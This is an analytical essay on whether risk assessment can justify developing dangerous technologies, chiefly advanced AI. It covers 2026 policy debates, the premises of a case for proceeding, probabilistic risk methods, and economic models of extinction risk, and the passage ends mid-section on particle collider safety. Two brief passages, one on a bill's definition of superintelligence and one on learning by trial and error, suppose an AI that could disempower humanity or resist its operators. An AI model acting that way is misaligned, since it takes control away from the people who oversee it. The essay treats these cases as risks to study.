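# Can Risk Assessment Justify Continuing to Develop Dangerous Technologies?

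## The case for proceeding and how a risk assessment is made

Risk assessment means identifying what could go wrong with an activity and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be. Nuclear operators, airlines, banks and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens all use it. The usual reply to people who want a technology stopped is now that its developers know about the danger, have assessed it, and are managing it. How much that reply can justify depends on what the assessment contains.

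A hazard is something that can cause harm, however likely that harm is. A risk is a possible harm described by its probability and severity. For example, a tank of chlorine beside a school is a hazard, and a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that the tank leaks and kills twenty people is a risk.

On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, 2026). *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. OpenAI released a new model, Astra, on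 the day of the announcement, and the company's president thought it might qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, took the opposite view at the end of November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calling stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build the technology first and that its benefits are great. He also believes that developers can build it safely, and said Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. He rejected the idea that AI is like a dice throw with fixed odds, arguing that developers choose how carefully to train, test and restrain their systems. In his view, the right choices can make the risks "very small". OpenAI took a similar position in *People must remain in control of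 the future* (2026), calling it imperative to keep building smarter AI, provided that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold.

Developers of hazardous technologies seldom write this argument out in full. It has five premises:

1. The assessors have identified the important hazards.
2. They have estimated the probability and severity of those hazards accurately enough.
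3. There is an acceptable level of risk, and someone entitled to set it has set it.
4. Safeguards keep the risk below that level, and work stops if they cannot.
5. Going ahead is then better than abandonment or delay.

If all five hold, development may continue. Call this the case for proceeding.

Most of the items on the list are disputed in the case of AI. Sanders challenges the companies' right to set the limit, arguing that a handful of them should not decide the future of humanity. OpenAI partly concedes this when it says that how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence is a question "that society must answer". The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders also recalled that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop if their technology outran their safeguards, and said that none had taken meaningful steps to back up that promise. OpenAI has since reported that it paused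 training of its most capable models in September, and that this hurt its competitive position. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he finds no explanation in Amodei's essay of why AI can be built safely, or of why Anthropic would notice if it could not and then stop. The evidence he finds missing from the essay might exist elsewhere.

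The premises depend on one another. Assessors can't estimate a hazard they haven't noticed, and if their estimates are wrong, they can't tell whether the safeguards keep the risk under the limit. Even together, the first four premises don't imply the fifth, because the residual risk, meaning what remains after all safeguards, may be tiny while a slower route offers the same benefits with less of it. A developer can also argue from the fifth premise alone, by pointing out that a rival will build the technology anyway. That may be a good argument, but it depends little on any assessment of the developer's own product.

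Accidents that no analyst foresaw help test whether assessors find the important hazards. The accuracy of their estimates can be judged by comparing the results of teams that assess the same installation, and by comparing predicted failures with observed ones in the records of reactors and the Space Shuttle. Who may accept a risk on behalf of others is a question for moral and political philosophy. In AI, the most direct evidence on safeguards and stopping comes from developers' safety frameworks (published rules linking what a model can do to the safeguards it requires) and from what developers did when they reached their own limits. Whether going ahead is better than the alternatives depends on the expected benefits, competition, what people learn by building, and which losses they could never reverse. Past decisions to pursue, pause or give up a technology are also relevant evidence.

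### What "technocratic" adds

A technocratic decision is one left to experts who treat it as a matter of measurement and method. In *Governing Emerging Solar Geoengineering*, which concerns proposals to cool the Earth by reflecting a little sunlight back into space, McLaren (2023) describes technocratic risk management as making risks "quantifiable and fungible" and delegating decisions to technical experts and markets. Fungible means interchangeable. Deaths, illness and lost property are all measured in one unit, usually money or years of life, so that a gain in one place can cancel a loss in another. For example, a 1 in 10 chance of killing one person and a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a thousand both come to 0.1 expected deaths. An assessor who works only with expected deaths will treat the two risks as equal, but many people would not, because only the second could wipe out a village.

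The technocratic version of the case for proceeding adds the claims that harms share a common unit and that skill in measuring them brings the right to decide about them. The case needs neither claim. A parliament could set the acceptable level of risk after a public debate, and it could refuse to trade deaths against revenue at all. The second claim seems weaker, because knowing how often valves stick gives an engineer no special authority over how many deaths a town should accept.

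McLaren reports a common defence of expert risk assessment, which is that the public appears to overestimate the physical risks of new technologies. Nuclear power is the standard example. He replies that public fear also reflects real experience of companies and politicians mismanaging risks, which a calculation of physical risk would miss. In his own field, solar geoengineering, experts acknowledge large uncertainties but often set aside the ones they cannot quantify. They note the physical danger of an abrupt halt to the cooling, but tend to consider it unlikely that governments or large companies would relax their emissions cuts once geoengineering was available.

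### The steps of risk management

Risk management is the process of assessing risks, reducing them, and deciding whether what remains is acceptable. It ought to begin by setting the acceptable level, because an organisation that picks its limit after seeing its own estimate can always pick one that it passes. In *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, Fry (2025) takes a list of tasks for risk-based regulators from the regulation scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin. The list begins with deciding who or what is at risk and how much of that risk is tolerable, and measurement cannot settle either question.

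The next step is to identify the risks. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) follows the international standard ISO 31000 and reviews techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. In scenario analysis, a team imagines future developments and asks what risks each would bring. In the fishbone method, the team starts from a harm and repeatedly asks how it might come about. Assessors then estimate the likelihood and consequences of each risk. If there are few records, they may use the Delphi technique, a procedure for collecting and collating expert forecasts. They then compare the result with the limit, often using a risk matrix, which combines likelihood and consequence in one grid. If the risk is too high, they reduce it by changing the design or adding a safeguard, and estimate it again.

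How well a risk assessment works depends a good deal on the hazard. European meat inspection, one of Fry's examples, is easier to assess than most technologies because it is clear who is at risk (the people who eat the meat) and there is a measurable sign of danger (bacteria such as salmonella).

Monitoring and reporting continue for as long as the technology is in use. The European Union's AI Act requires both for systems it classes as high-risk. According to Fry, the provider must keep identifying risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life, and estimate how likely they are under both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Those who deploy the system must report serious incidents to the authorities, and a system that changes substantially must pass its assessment again.

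Companies must also choose when to assess risks. Koessler and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society. In it, 98 per cent agreed that companies building artificial general intelligence should assess risks before deployment, and 94 per cent agreed that they should also do so before training. Koessler and Schuett add that companies need structures to ensure that the results affect decisions. Otherwise, even a finding of serious risk would not trigger a company's promise to stop.

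### Fault trees and event trees

For engineered systems, the estimating step is often a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which calculates the frequency of accidents by combining the failure rates of a system's parts. Reactor disasters are too rare for engineers to count them as insurers count car crashes, but pumps and valves fail often enough to provide statistics. The Reactor Safety Study used this method for American nuclear plants in 1975.

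A fault tree starts from an unwanted event and works backwards to the smaller failures that could produce it. In an invented reactor, the emergency cooling fails if both of its pumps fail or if the electrical supply they share fails. Each pump fails 1 time in 50 when the operators need it, so both fail together 1 time in 2,500, or 4 in 10,000. The supply fails 6 times in 10,000. An "and" in the tree multiplies probabilities and an "or" adds them (very nearly, when they are small), so the cooling fails 10 times in 10,000, or 1 in 1,000.

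An event tree runs forwards. It starts from an initiating event and splits at each safeguard, one branch for success and one for failure. In the invented reactor a pipe breaks with a probability of 1 in 1,000 a year. The cooling then fails 1 time in 1,000. The containment, a sealed building that should keep radioactive material inside, fails 1 time in 100. Along the worst branch:

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000,000 a year

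If the regulator allows at most a 1 in 1 million chance of a large radiation release per year, this plant passes by a factor of 100.

Multiplying the figures is sound only if each one still holds after the earlier failures have occurred. The containment's failure rate of 1 in 100 must apply to accidents where the cooling has already failed, and it may not. Suppose the valves that seal the building use the same electrical supply as the cooling pumps, and that faults in this supply cause six in ten cooling failures. The containment then fails in all of those cases and still fails 1 time in 100 in the rest. Its failure rate, given that the cooling has failed, rises from 0.01 to about 0.6, which makes a release roughly 60 times more likely, at about 6 in 10 million a year. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event or fault disables several safeguards at once.

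Now go back to the original figures and add a flood, with a probability of 1 in 10,000 a year, that drowns the cooling and the containment systems together. A reactor core goes on producing heat after shutdown, so the loss of cooling is enough to overheat it and no pipe has to break. Every such flood ends in a release:

1/10,000 + 1/100,000,000 ≈ 1/10,000 a year

The risk is about 10,000 times larger than the first answer, and the plant now fails the regulator's test by a factor of 100. Every figure in the first calculation was right, but the analyst had left out a branch. Better equipment on the original branches would hardly lower the total. Cooling ten times as reliable, for example, would cut only the pipe-break path, to 1 in a billion a year. So anyone who reports a risk of 1 in 100 million is also claiming that nothing missing from the tree causes the same accident more often than that,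 which is much harder to know than the failure rate of a pump.

Analysts are aware of the problem, and a competent PRA includes floods, earthquakes, human error and shared equipment. There is also a respectable case that the wider approach works. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, counts civil aviation and civilian nuclear power among the successes of risk management. It credits redundant safeguards, which stop a failure from spreading, and the concentration of the danger in fairly few facilities run by competent organisations, which makes it easier to pass lessons on. It also concedes that knowledge of such systems is poorest just after a significant innovation and improves as operators gain experience with a stable design. A developer seeking permission for something new is therefore asking when knowledge of the system is poorest.

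AI risks are hard to assess for reasons beyond the technology's short operating record. Koessler and Schuett suspect that fault trees and event trees alone may be too simple for catastrophic risks from AI, because these risks arise from interacting technical, economic and political events as well as from component failures. They recommend combining several techniques with tests of what the models can do and are inclined to do, but they still do not expect the established methods to be sufficient.

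### Risk and deep uncertainty

Engineers can estimate how often a pipe will fail because failures of thousands of similar pipes have been recorded. Where no comparable records exist, assessors may face deep uncertainty, in which nobody can credibly specify the possible outcomes or their probabilities. Fry, drawing on Black, argues that certain AI technologies fall into this category, and that speaking of their "risks" suggests a calculation nobody can perform. People still offer numbers. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate in physics whose work underlies much of modern AI, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026). This figure is an informed person's degree of belief. It may be a good reason for alarm, but it is not as well supported as a failure rate calculated from records. The same is true of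 Amodei's estimate of "very small", which also depends on people making the right choices.

Novelty alone does not create deep uncertainty. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that many new technologies do their harm through old mechanisms. A new engine, for example, burns fuel and emits pollutants whose behaviour chemists already understand, so regulators can estimate much of the damage before anyone sells it. Harm is harder to estimate when its mechanism is newly discovered, when it depends on how people and governments react, or when a technology's capabilities are too broad to define well. At least the last two conditions apply to general-purpose AI. The difficulty can also vary within a single product. A developer can measure how often a model refuses a standard set of dangerous requests, but has no comparable way to measure how likely the model is to set off a conflict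 between states.

In such cases, McLaren advises resisting arbitrary numbers and leaving the weighing to open political deliberation. Military and security planners instead reason from the worst plausible case. McLaren thinks that in his field this would probably overstate the technology's dangers and could shut down open research, while the technocratic method would probably understate the dangers. A defender of proceeding can try to show, without claiming an accurate estimate, that even the worst plausible outcome is tolerable, or that development will go in steps small enough to stop in time. Either argument would save a weaker version of the second premise, but would need its own evidence.

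### What the alternatives are

The fifth premise compares proceeding with an alternative, which could take several quite different forms. Abandonment, which some authors call relinquishment, is a decision not to develop a technology at all. The ban on superintelligence in the Sanders and Casar bill is an example. A moratorium is a halt that ends once stated conditions hold. The same bill's pause on advanced AI is a moratorium because it would end when a new regulator was running and had clear rules and a process for reviewing models. Some calls to stop fall between the two. The Berkeley statistician Will Fithian, quoted in Common Dreams, wants companies to stop training new frontier models immediately and the government to negotiate a deal with China. His aim is to let society adapt and deliberate, but he sets no conditions for ending the halt.

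Developers can proceed more slowly, with more time between steps. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls careful building a "middle way" between building recklessly fast and not building, which he says would forgo the benefits or hand them to authoritarian powers. In November Anthropic put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and Amodei promised a longer delay if safety work had not progressed enough by then, as WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported. He also wants Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using their newest models to build the next ones, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* (2026).

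Development under safeguards sets conditions on the work but does not fix its pace. Examples include OpenAI's proposal about capability thresholds and Amodei's proposal to block the training or deployment of models whose capabilities pass a threshold without matching improvements in safety. Applied strictly, this approach becomes a moratorium whenever safeguards fall behind, but if the work never actually stops, it is hard to distinguish from simply proceeding.

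The choice of alternative can decide a risk comparison before anyone estimates the risks. McLaren warns against comparing well-governed geoengineering with failing efforts to cut emissions, and wants analysts to include other policies instead of offering a choice between the technology and the danger it addresses. Similarly, a carefully built American AI system looks good beside a careless one built by an authoritarian state, but it could also be compared with a pause that both countries observe. Mowshowitz asks Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if it included all relevant parties. If Amodei would, the obstacle is diplomatic; otherwise, his argument has to rest only on the benefits of AI and his belief that developers can build it safely.

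## Theoretical reasons to proceed: expected benefit, learning and competition

The fifth premise, that going ahead is better than abandoning or delaying the technology, depends on its value and what would happen without it.

### The expected-value test

The expected value of a choice is the sum of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A developer who follows this test proceeds when:

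benefit − (probability of disaster × loss) > value of the best alternative

Suppose a technology would bring benefits worth $100 billion but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster that costs $10 trillion. The expected loss is $10 billion, so proceeding is worth $90 billion. That is better than a slower and safer programme worth $70 billion, net of its own expected losses. If the disaster would cost $50 trillion at the same probability, proceeding is worth only $50 billion and the slower programme is better. The slower programme becomes the better choice once the cost of the disaster exceeds $30 trillion. A developer who compares proceeding only with abandonment, valued here at zero, would favour proceeding until that cost reached $100 trillion.

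The test gives extreme answers when the possible loss is human extinction. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021), a critique of research on extinction, cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that if there is even a 1 per cent chance that 10⁵⁴ people will one day exist, the tiniest cut in the risk of extinction is worth more than saving a billion lives now. With a loss that large, no realistic probability is low enough to justify proceeding. But someone who thinks those people will exist only if we build the technology can count them as a benefit, and then the test justifies almost any gamble. Cremer and Kemp add that the test is least reliable under deep uncertainty.

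### How much risk faster growth is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) puts a finite value on avoiding extinction, based on how much Americans value their own lives. A year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. In his simpler model, AI raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. One more year of AI therefore adds 10 per cent to consumption, while the risk of extinction brings an expected loss equivalent to 6 per cent of consumption, so society should continue. If the annual risk is 2 per cent, the expected loss rises to 12 per cent and society should never start. Jones calls these two risk figures "completely made up", but they show that a small change in the estimated risk can reverse the decision.

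Even at 1 per cent a year, it eventually makes sense to stop, because richer people have more to lose and less use for extra money. How soon depends on the utility function, which describes how much well-being people get from each level of consumption. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, so well-being can rise without limit. Economists often assume that returns diminish faster than this, at a rate set by a parameter called γ. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much well-being as the one before, so total well-being has an upper limit.

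With logarithmic utility, Jones finds that society should run the AI for 40 years, which would multiply consumption by 55 and carry a 1 in 3 chance of extinction. With γ at 2, it should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57 per cent and a total extinction risk of 4 per cent. With γ at 3, it should accept a risk of only 2 per cent.

His second model treats the danger as a single gamble, taken when society adopts AI, and compares the result with a world that has no AI and grows by 2 per cent a year. These are the highest risks of extinction worth accepting:

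| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Even infinite consumption justifies little risk when γ is 2, because utility has a ceiling. If life today has a utility of 6, Jones's figures put that ceiling at 7, so no amount of wealth can raise utility by more than a sixth. Ordinary growth would deliver half of that gain anyway, once future years are discounted. AI therefore accounts for one-fourteenth of the future's value, and a risk above one-fourteenth, or 7.1 per cent, isn't worth taking.

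Longer lives change the answer much more. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and the value of extra years isn't capped as the value of extra consumption is. The benefit is also in the same units as the danger, since both are changes in the chance of dying. Jones finds the near-total tolerance of risk in the logarithmic case unappealing, and notes that much of economics assumes a γ above 1. If he is right, faster growth alone justifies a risk of a few per cent at most, and anyone defending a larger risk has to show that AI will greatly extend human life.

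Jones notes that his models leave out safety research and the option to delay until the risk falls. They also treat the certain death of a tenth of the population as equal to a 1 in 10 chance of extinction. Many people consider extinction worse, and counting it as worse would lower the cut-offs. The second model compares proceeding with a world without AI, so a risk below the cut-off shows only that proceeding is better than abandoning AI, and a slower route might be better than either.

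### Longer lives and the timing of superintelligence

Bostrom's recent work makes life extension the main benefit. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, rejects the comparison of AI development to Russian roulette, because people are dying anyway, about 170,000 of them every day. He prefers the comparison to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have risky surgery. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it immediately, with a probability x of killing everyone, increases life expectancy compared with never launching it if:

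(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97 per cent, but that limit depends heavily on how much the medicine extends life. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 per cent.

Bostrom then adds the option of delaying the launch. Safety research lowers the risk during the delay, but people go on dying. In most of his cases, the best delay is less than ten years. It is longest when safety research progresses at a moderate rate, because very fast progress soon makes further waiting unnecessary and very slow progress makes it nearly useless. If the risk starts extremely high and hardly falls, the best choice is never to launch.

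Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after developers have a system ready to deploy, because they can then study the system itself. He often favours developing the technology quickly and then pausing for a few months to a few years before deploying it. When safety tests are available, the best plan is to launch soon after repeated passes and wait after failures, rather than set a fixed date. Bostrom warns that the tests are valuable only if the people in charge let the results change their decision. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls Bostrom's paper accelerationist and finds that position abhorrent. The label is partly accurate, because when Bostrom lets the decision-maker choose the speed of development as well as the length of the pause, in many of his scenarios it is best to launch earlier than would otherwise happen.

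The 97 per cent figure also leaves out future generations, because Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist. His calculation therefore treats extinction as no worse than the deaths of everyone now alive. He cites his earlier finding that very long delays can be best for humanity as a whole if they reduce the risk of extinction. In an online discussion of the paper, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, one critic objects that the calculation assumes away nearly all the moral and practical problems and has almost no relevance for policy. Another commenter, apparently Bostrom, replies that counting only existing people is not the moral view he would endorse all things considered, but that it is worth studying as one part of a more complicated view.

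Even among people alive today, the best choice differs from person to person. Jones and Bostrom both conclude that poor people should accept larger gambles than well-off people, and Bostrom says the same of the old and the sick. But everyone has to take this gamble together, so a launch that suits a dying 80-year-old would impose the same risk on a healthy child.

### Speed and cumulative risk

Another argument for going faster is that the world is already dangerous. Leopold Aschenbrenner made this argument in a 2020 paper and developed it with Philip Trammell in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). Bostrom summarises the 2020 version as describing a "time of perils", in which people are advanced enough to build doomsday technologies but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth could shorten that period and improve the odds of long-run survival, even if it raised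 the danger in the short run. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that faster growth helps because the world spends less time at each dangerous level of technology and because richer people are willing to sacrifice more consumption for safety.

Some invented figures show how the first reason works. If the dangerous period lasts 100 years and carries a 0.2 per cent risk of catastrophe each year, the total risk is about 18 per cent. Getting through it in 50 years cuts the total to under 10 per cent. But if the rush also doubles the annual risk to 0.4 per cent, the total returns to about 18 per cent. Speed helps only if it shortens the period by a larger factor than it raises the annual risk. It also doesn't reduce a danger that comes from a technology's arrival rather than from the years spent living with it. If switching on a superintelligent system has a 1 in 10 chance of ending in disaster,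 doing it sooner doesn't lower that chance, and may raise it because safety researchers have had less time.

The second reason depends on whether people actually pay for the extra safety. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) notes that society in effect spent 4 per cent of GDP during the Covid pandemic to reduce a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. To estimate the best level of spending on AI risk, he runs 10 million simulations in which the risk of extinction from AI lies between 0 and 2 per cent and the effectiveness of spending varies widely. The best level averages about 8 per cent of GDP, even if people care nothing for future generations. In a third of the simulations it is zero, because the risk is too small or spending does too little to reduce it. Jones believes that the world is underinvesting in AI safety. If he is right, the protection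 that Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument relies on may not arrive in time.

### Learning by trial and error

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the classic argument for learning by doing in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He opposed requiring proof that something is harmless before anyone may try it. He argued that people discover most dangers by trying things, so banning trials also prevents discoveries that would make later trials safer. Caution can also cause deaths, as when a regulator holds back a good drug for five years and patients die waiting for it. The regulator never meets these patients, but their deaths matter as much as those caused by a bad drug. Wildavsky also thought that wealth protects people, because richer societies can afford better food, medicine and buildings, and recover from disasters more easily.

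Learning from accidents is a good argument for proceeding with ladders, drugs and aircraft. Each plane crash kills some people, but engineers learn from it how to prevent the next one, and over many flights that knowledge saves more lives than the crash took. This benefit requires many flights after the crash. If the first serious error kills everyone, nobody is left to learn from it. Small trials and near misses can still teach something, but only if they fail in the same way as the full-scale technology. A weak AI system that obeys its operators because it has no means of resisting them provides little evidence about one that could resist.

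Wildavsky's argument therefore supports proceeding in steps small enough to survive. *Technology Speed Limits*, by the economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), works out how large those steps should be when two kinds of learning are available. Learning by doing means scaling a technology up and observing its effects, though the expansion may be irreversible. Learning by waiting means keeping the scale fixed while time passes, which delays the benefits. Neither can fully replace the other. For example, giving a drug to 100,000 people for a month will reveal its rare, immediate side effects, while giving it to 100 people for ten years will reveal its common, slow ones. Both trials will probably miss a rare side effect that takes ten years to develop.

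In their model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology that is either good or bad, and it can never scale back down. The company knows at least as much as the regulator about the danger. It is too willing to gamble, because it gains more from success or suffers less from failure than society does. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* gives some independent support for this last assumption. In that model, risks of a few per cent can easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even larger ones.

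The regulator's best policy is a speed limit that adapts as evidence comes in. The regulator works out how fast it would scale up the technology itself, using only its own information, and forbids the company to go any faster. The company pays no tax or penalty if it stays within the limit.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy gives society a better worst-case guarantee, whatever the company knows and however far its incentives differ from society's. If the company knows nothing extra, the regulator can't improve on its own plan, so no policy can guarantee more than that plan delivers. If the company does know more, it can use that knowledge only to go slower. A company that likes to gamble will hold back only if it has bad news or expects that waiting may bring some, and society benefits from that caution even more than the company does. They also prove that, for a finite set of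 technology levels, this is the only policy with that guarantee that a regulator would never have reason to abandon partway through. The results still hold if waiting gives people time to make the technology safer as well as to learn about it.

In the model, going ahead at a controlled pace is better than either racing or refusing to start, unless the evidence is so bad that the limit stays at zero. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments now seems premature, since continued scaling has taught people a great deal about AI's benefits and dangers. But the guarantee protects society against mistakes about the company, not about the technology. To set the limit, the regulator must already have a probability that the technology is bad and an estimate of the harm at each scale, which the second premise is supposed to supply. Harm also rises smoothly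 with scale in the model, whereas the objection to Wildavsky concerns a step that looks small and turns out to be fatal. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

### If others will build it anyway

All these arguments need at least a rough estimate of the danger, but for the argument from competition a ranking of the risks is enough. Imagine a company that gives its own system a 30 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival's system a 40 per cent chance. If the rival will certainly build its system unless the company builds first, going ahead reduces the risk from 40 per cent to 30. No regulator would accept a risk of 30 per cent, but the company needn't claim that it is acceptable. The argument doesn't need the third and fourth premises, or a low figure in the second. A developer that relies on it can't also offer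 a reassuring risk assessment as its reason for proceeding.

The argument holds only if the rival will build its system regardless of what the company does, and if getting there first prevents that system from being dangerous. Both conditions are hard to meet. If both systems go ahead and their failures are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (0.7 × 0.6), or 58 per cent, which is worse than leaving the rival to build alone. The rival may be making the same calculation, in which case each company races because the other does, although both might prefer that neither built a system.

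A more general version is Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, which Sandberg quotes in *Differential Technology Development* as the claim that, unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. One reason to believe it is what Sandberg and others call the unilateralist's curse. If many groups can each release something dangerous, it will be released if even one of them misjudges the danger. If each group independently has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly going ahead, the chance that at least one does is about 23 per cent with five groups and about 92 per cent with 50. Sandberg therefore recommends better coordination, or at least shared information, so that the groups' mistakes are no longer independent.

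The conjecture gives little indication of when a technology will be developed. One of Sandberg's examples is the mechanical computer that Charles Babbage imagined in the 1820s. Nineteenth-century workshops could probably have built it, but most of it was not built until 1991. If a dangerous technology is inevitable but could be delayed by 50 years, the delay may be very valuable. Someone who uses the conjecture to defend building the technology now also has to show that a delay is impossible or would do no good.

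Cremer and Kemp say nobody has shown that stopping a technology isn't a serious option. They find three versions of this claim in the literature on existential risk. The first is technological determinism, the view that technology advances along a path nobody can change. The second is that military and economic competition will almost certainly produce any technology that gives a strong strategic advantage. The third and most modest is that stopping a technology is possible but a poor use of effort. Cremer and Kemp find no compelling analysis behind the third version, and argue that in practice it leads to the same advice as determinism. They also suspect that some writers call stopping impossible because they don't want it to happen. The view Cremer and Kemp criticise counts a permanent failure to develop advanced technology as an existential catastrophe. The field is often more willing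 to recommend stopping dangerous research in biology, and they have seen no convincing explanation for the difference.

Their argument puts the burden of proof on those who dismiss stopping, but it doesn't show that stopping would work. They cite the 1976 treaty against military weather modification as a success, though Sandberg notes that the technology was already limited and unreliable. Sandberg concludes from his own survey that bans tend to work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one authority can decide and enforce. They tend to fail when the technology is cheap and easy to hide, when the rewards are high, or when many parties are involved. Advanced AI has features from both lists, since training the largest models takes huge data centres, but demand is enormous and several companies and governments are competing. A pause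 on training the largest models may therefore be easier to enforce than a ban on AI in general, and could work even if the ban would fail.

### Changing the order of invention

Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which Sandberg defines as speeding up technologies that reduce risk relative to those that increase it. The policy is for people who doubt they can stop a dangerous technology but think they can influence what arrives before it. For example, cryptographers are already developing encryption that quantum computers will not be able to break, although no one yet has a quantum computer powerful enough to break today's encryption. For dangerous pathogen research, the equivalent would be to develop vaccines that work against the whole class of pathogens under study. Sandberg points out that the unilateralist's curse works in society's favour here, since a useful safety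 project needs only one willing funder.

The policy requires people to know in advance which technologies are dangerous, and they are often wrong. Soviet censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that don't reflect radar because they saw no military value in it, and American engineers used it for the stealth bomber. Sandberg considers general-purpose technologies especially hard to judge. Cremer and Kemp ask why it should be easier to speed up and slow down many connected technologies around the world than to ban one. Sandberg can partly answer them, because he concentrates on speeding up protective technologies, which doesn't require anyone else's agreement. But in that form the policy supports funding safety research, and gives no one a reason to build the dangerous technology sooner.

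Other dangers are a reason to develop a dangerous technology only if that technology would protect people from them. Sandberg reports an argument that a safe superintelligence might defend humanity against engineered pathogens and other threats, so the longer people wait for it, the longer they live with those dangers. He says researchers still dispute whether this argument is correct. It also assumes that the superintelligence is safe, which the developer's risk assessment would have to show.

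## Theoretical objections: faulty calculations, missed hazards and irreversible loss

Even if a technology is worth having, its developers must still defend the first two premises: that assessors have found the important hazards, and that their estimates of those hazards are accurate enough. Some philosophers and physicists argue that no assessment can establish either premise as firmly as its figures imply, a problem that matters most when the possible loss is greatest.

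### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in a billion. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) argues that readers shouldn't adopt that figure, because it holds only if the report's argument is sound, and experts make mistakes in far more than one in a billion arguments.

Let X stand for the catastrophe and A for the statement that the safety argument is sound. The catastrophe can happen when A is true or when A is false. Adding the two possibilities gives:

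P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given that", so P(X|A) is the chance of catastrophe given that the argument is sound. That is the only one of these quantities the report provides. Now suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is:

P(X) = (1/1,000,000,000 × 999/1,000) + (1/1,000 × 1/1,000) ≈ 1/1,000,000

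The risk is about a thousand times larger than the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Even if the report had found the catastrophe impossible, the risk would still be 1 in a million.

Ord and his co-authors estimate the chance of a flaw from how often journals retract papers. The raw rate in a large medical database is about 6 in 100,000. One statistical model suggests it would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so serious errors are probably more common than that, though physics may have fewer than medicine.

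The correction makes little difference to a large estimate. It might turn 10 per cent into 10.001 per cent, so it hardly affects a figure like Hinton's 10 to 20 per cent for human extinction from AI. It matters when someone claims that a disaster is extremely unlikely, because almost any doubt about such a claim pushes the risk up. (If a report claimed that a disaster was almost certain, doubt would push the risk down.)

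Ord and colleagues divide the possible errors into errors of calculation, model and theory. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because of a calculation error that confused imperial and metric units, and hospital staff get the dose wrong in roughly 1 to 2 per cent of cases. A model can also leave out something that the underlying theory covers. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model neglected lithium-7. Fallout from the test killed a Japanese fisherman. The theory itself may also be inadequate. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactivity was warming it.

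### Safety reports on particle colliders

Their test case is the safety of particle colliders, which smash particles together at nearly the speed of light. Critics worried that collisions at the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven in New York, or the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, near Geneva, might end the world in one of three ways. A collision might make a black hole that swallowed the Earth. It might make a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter that could convert everything it touched into more of itself. Or it might tip empty space into a lower-energy state, creating a bubble that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path.

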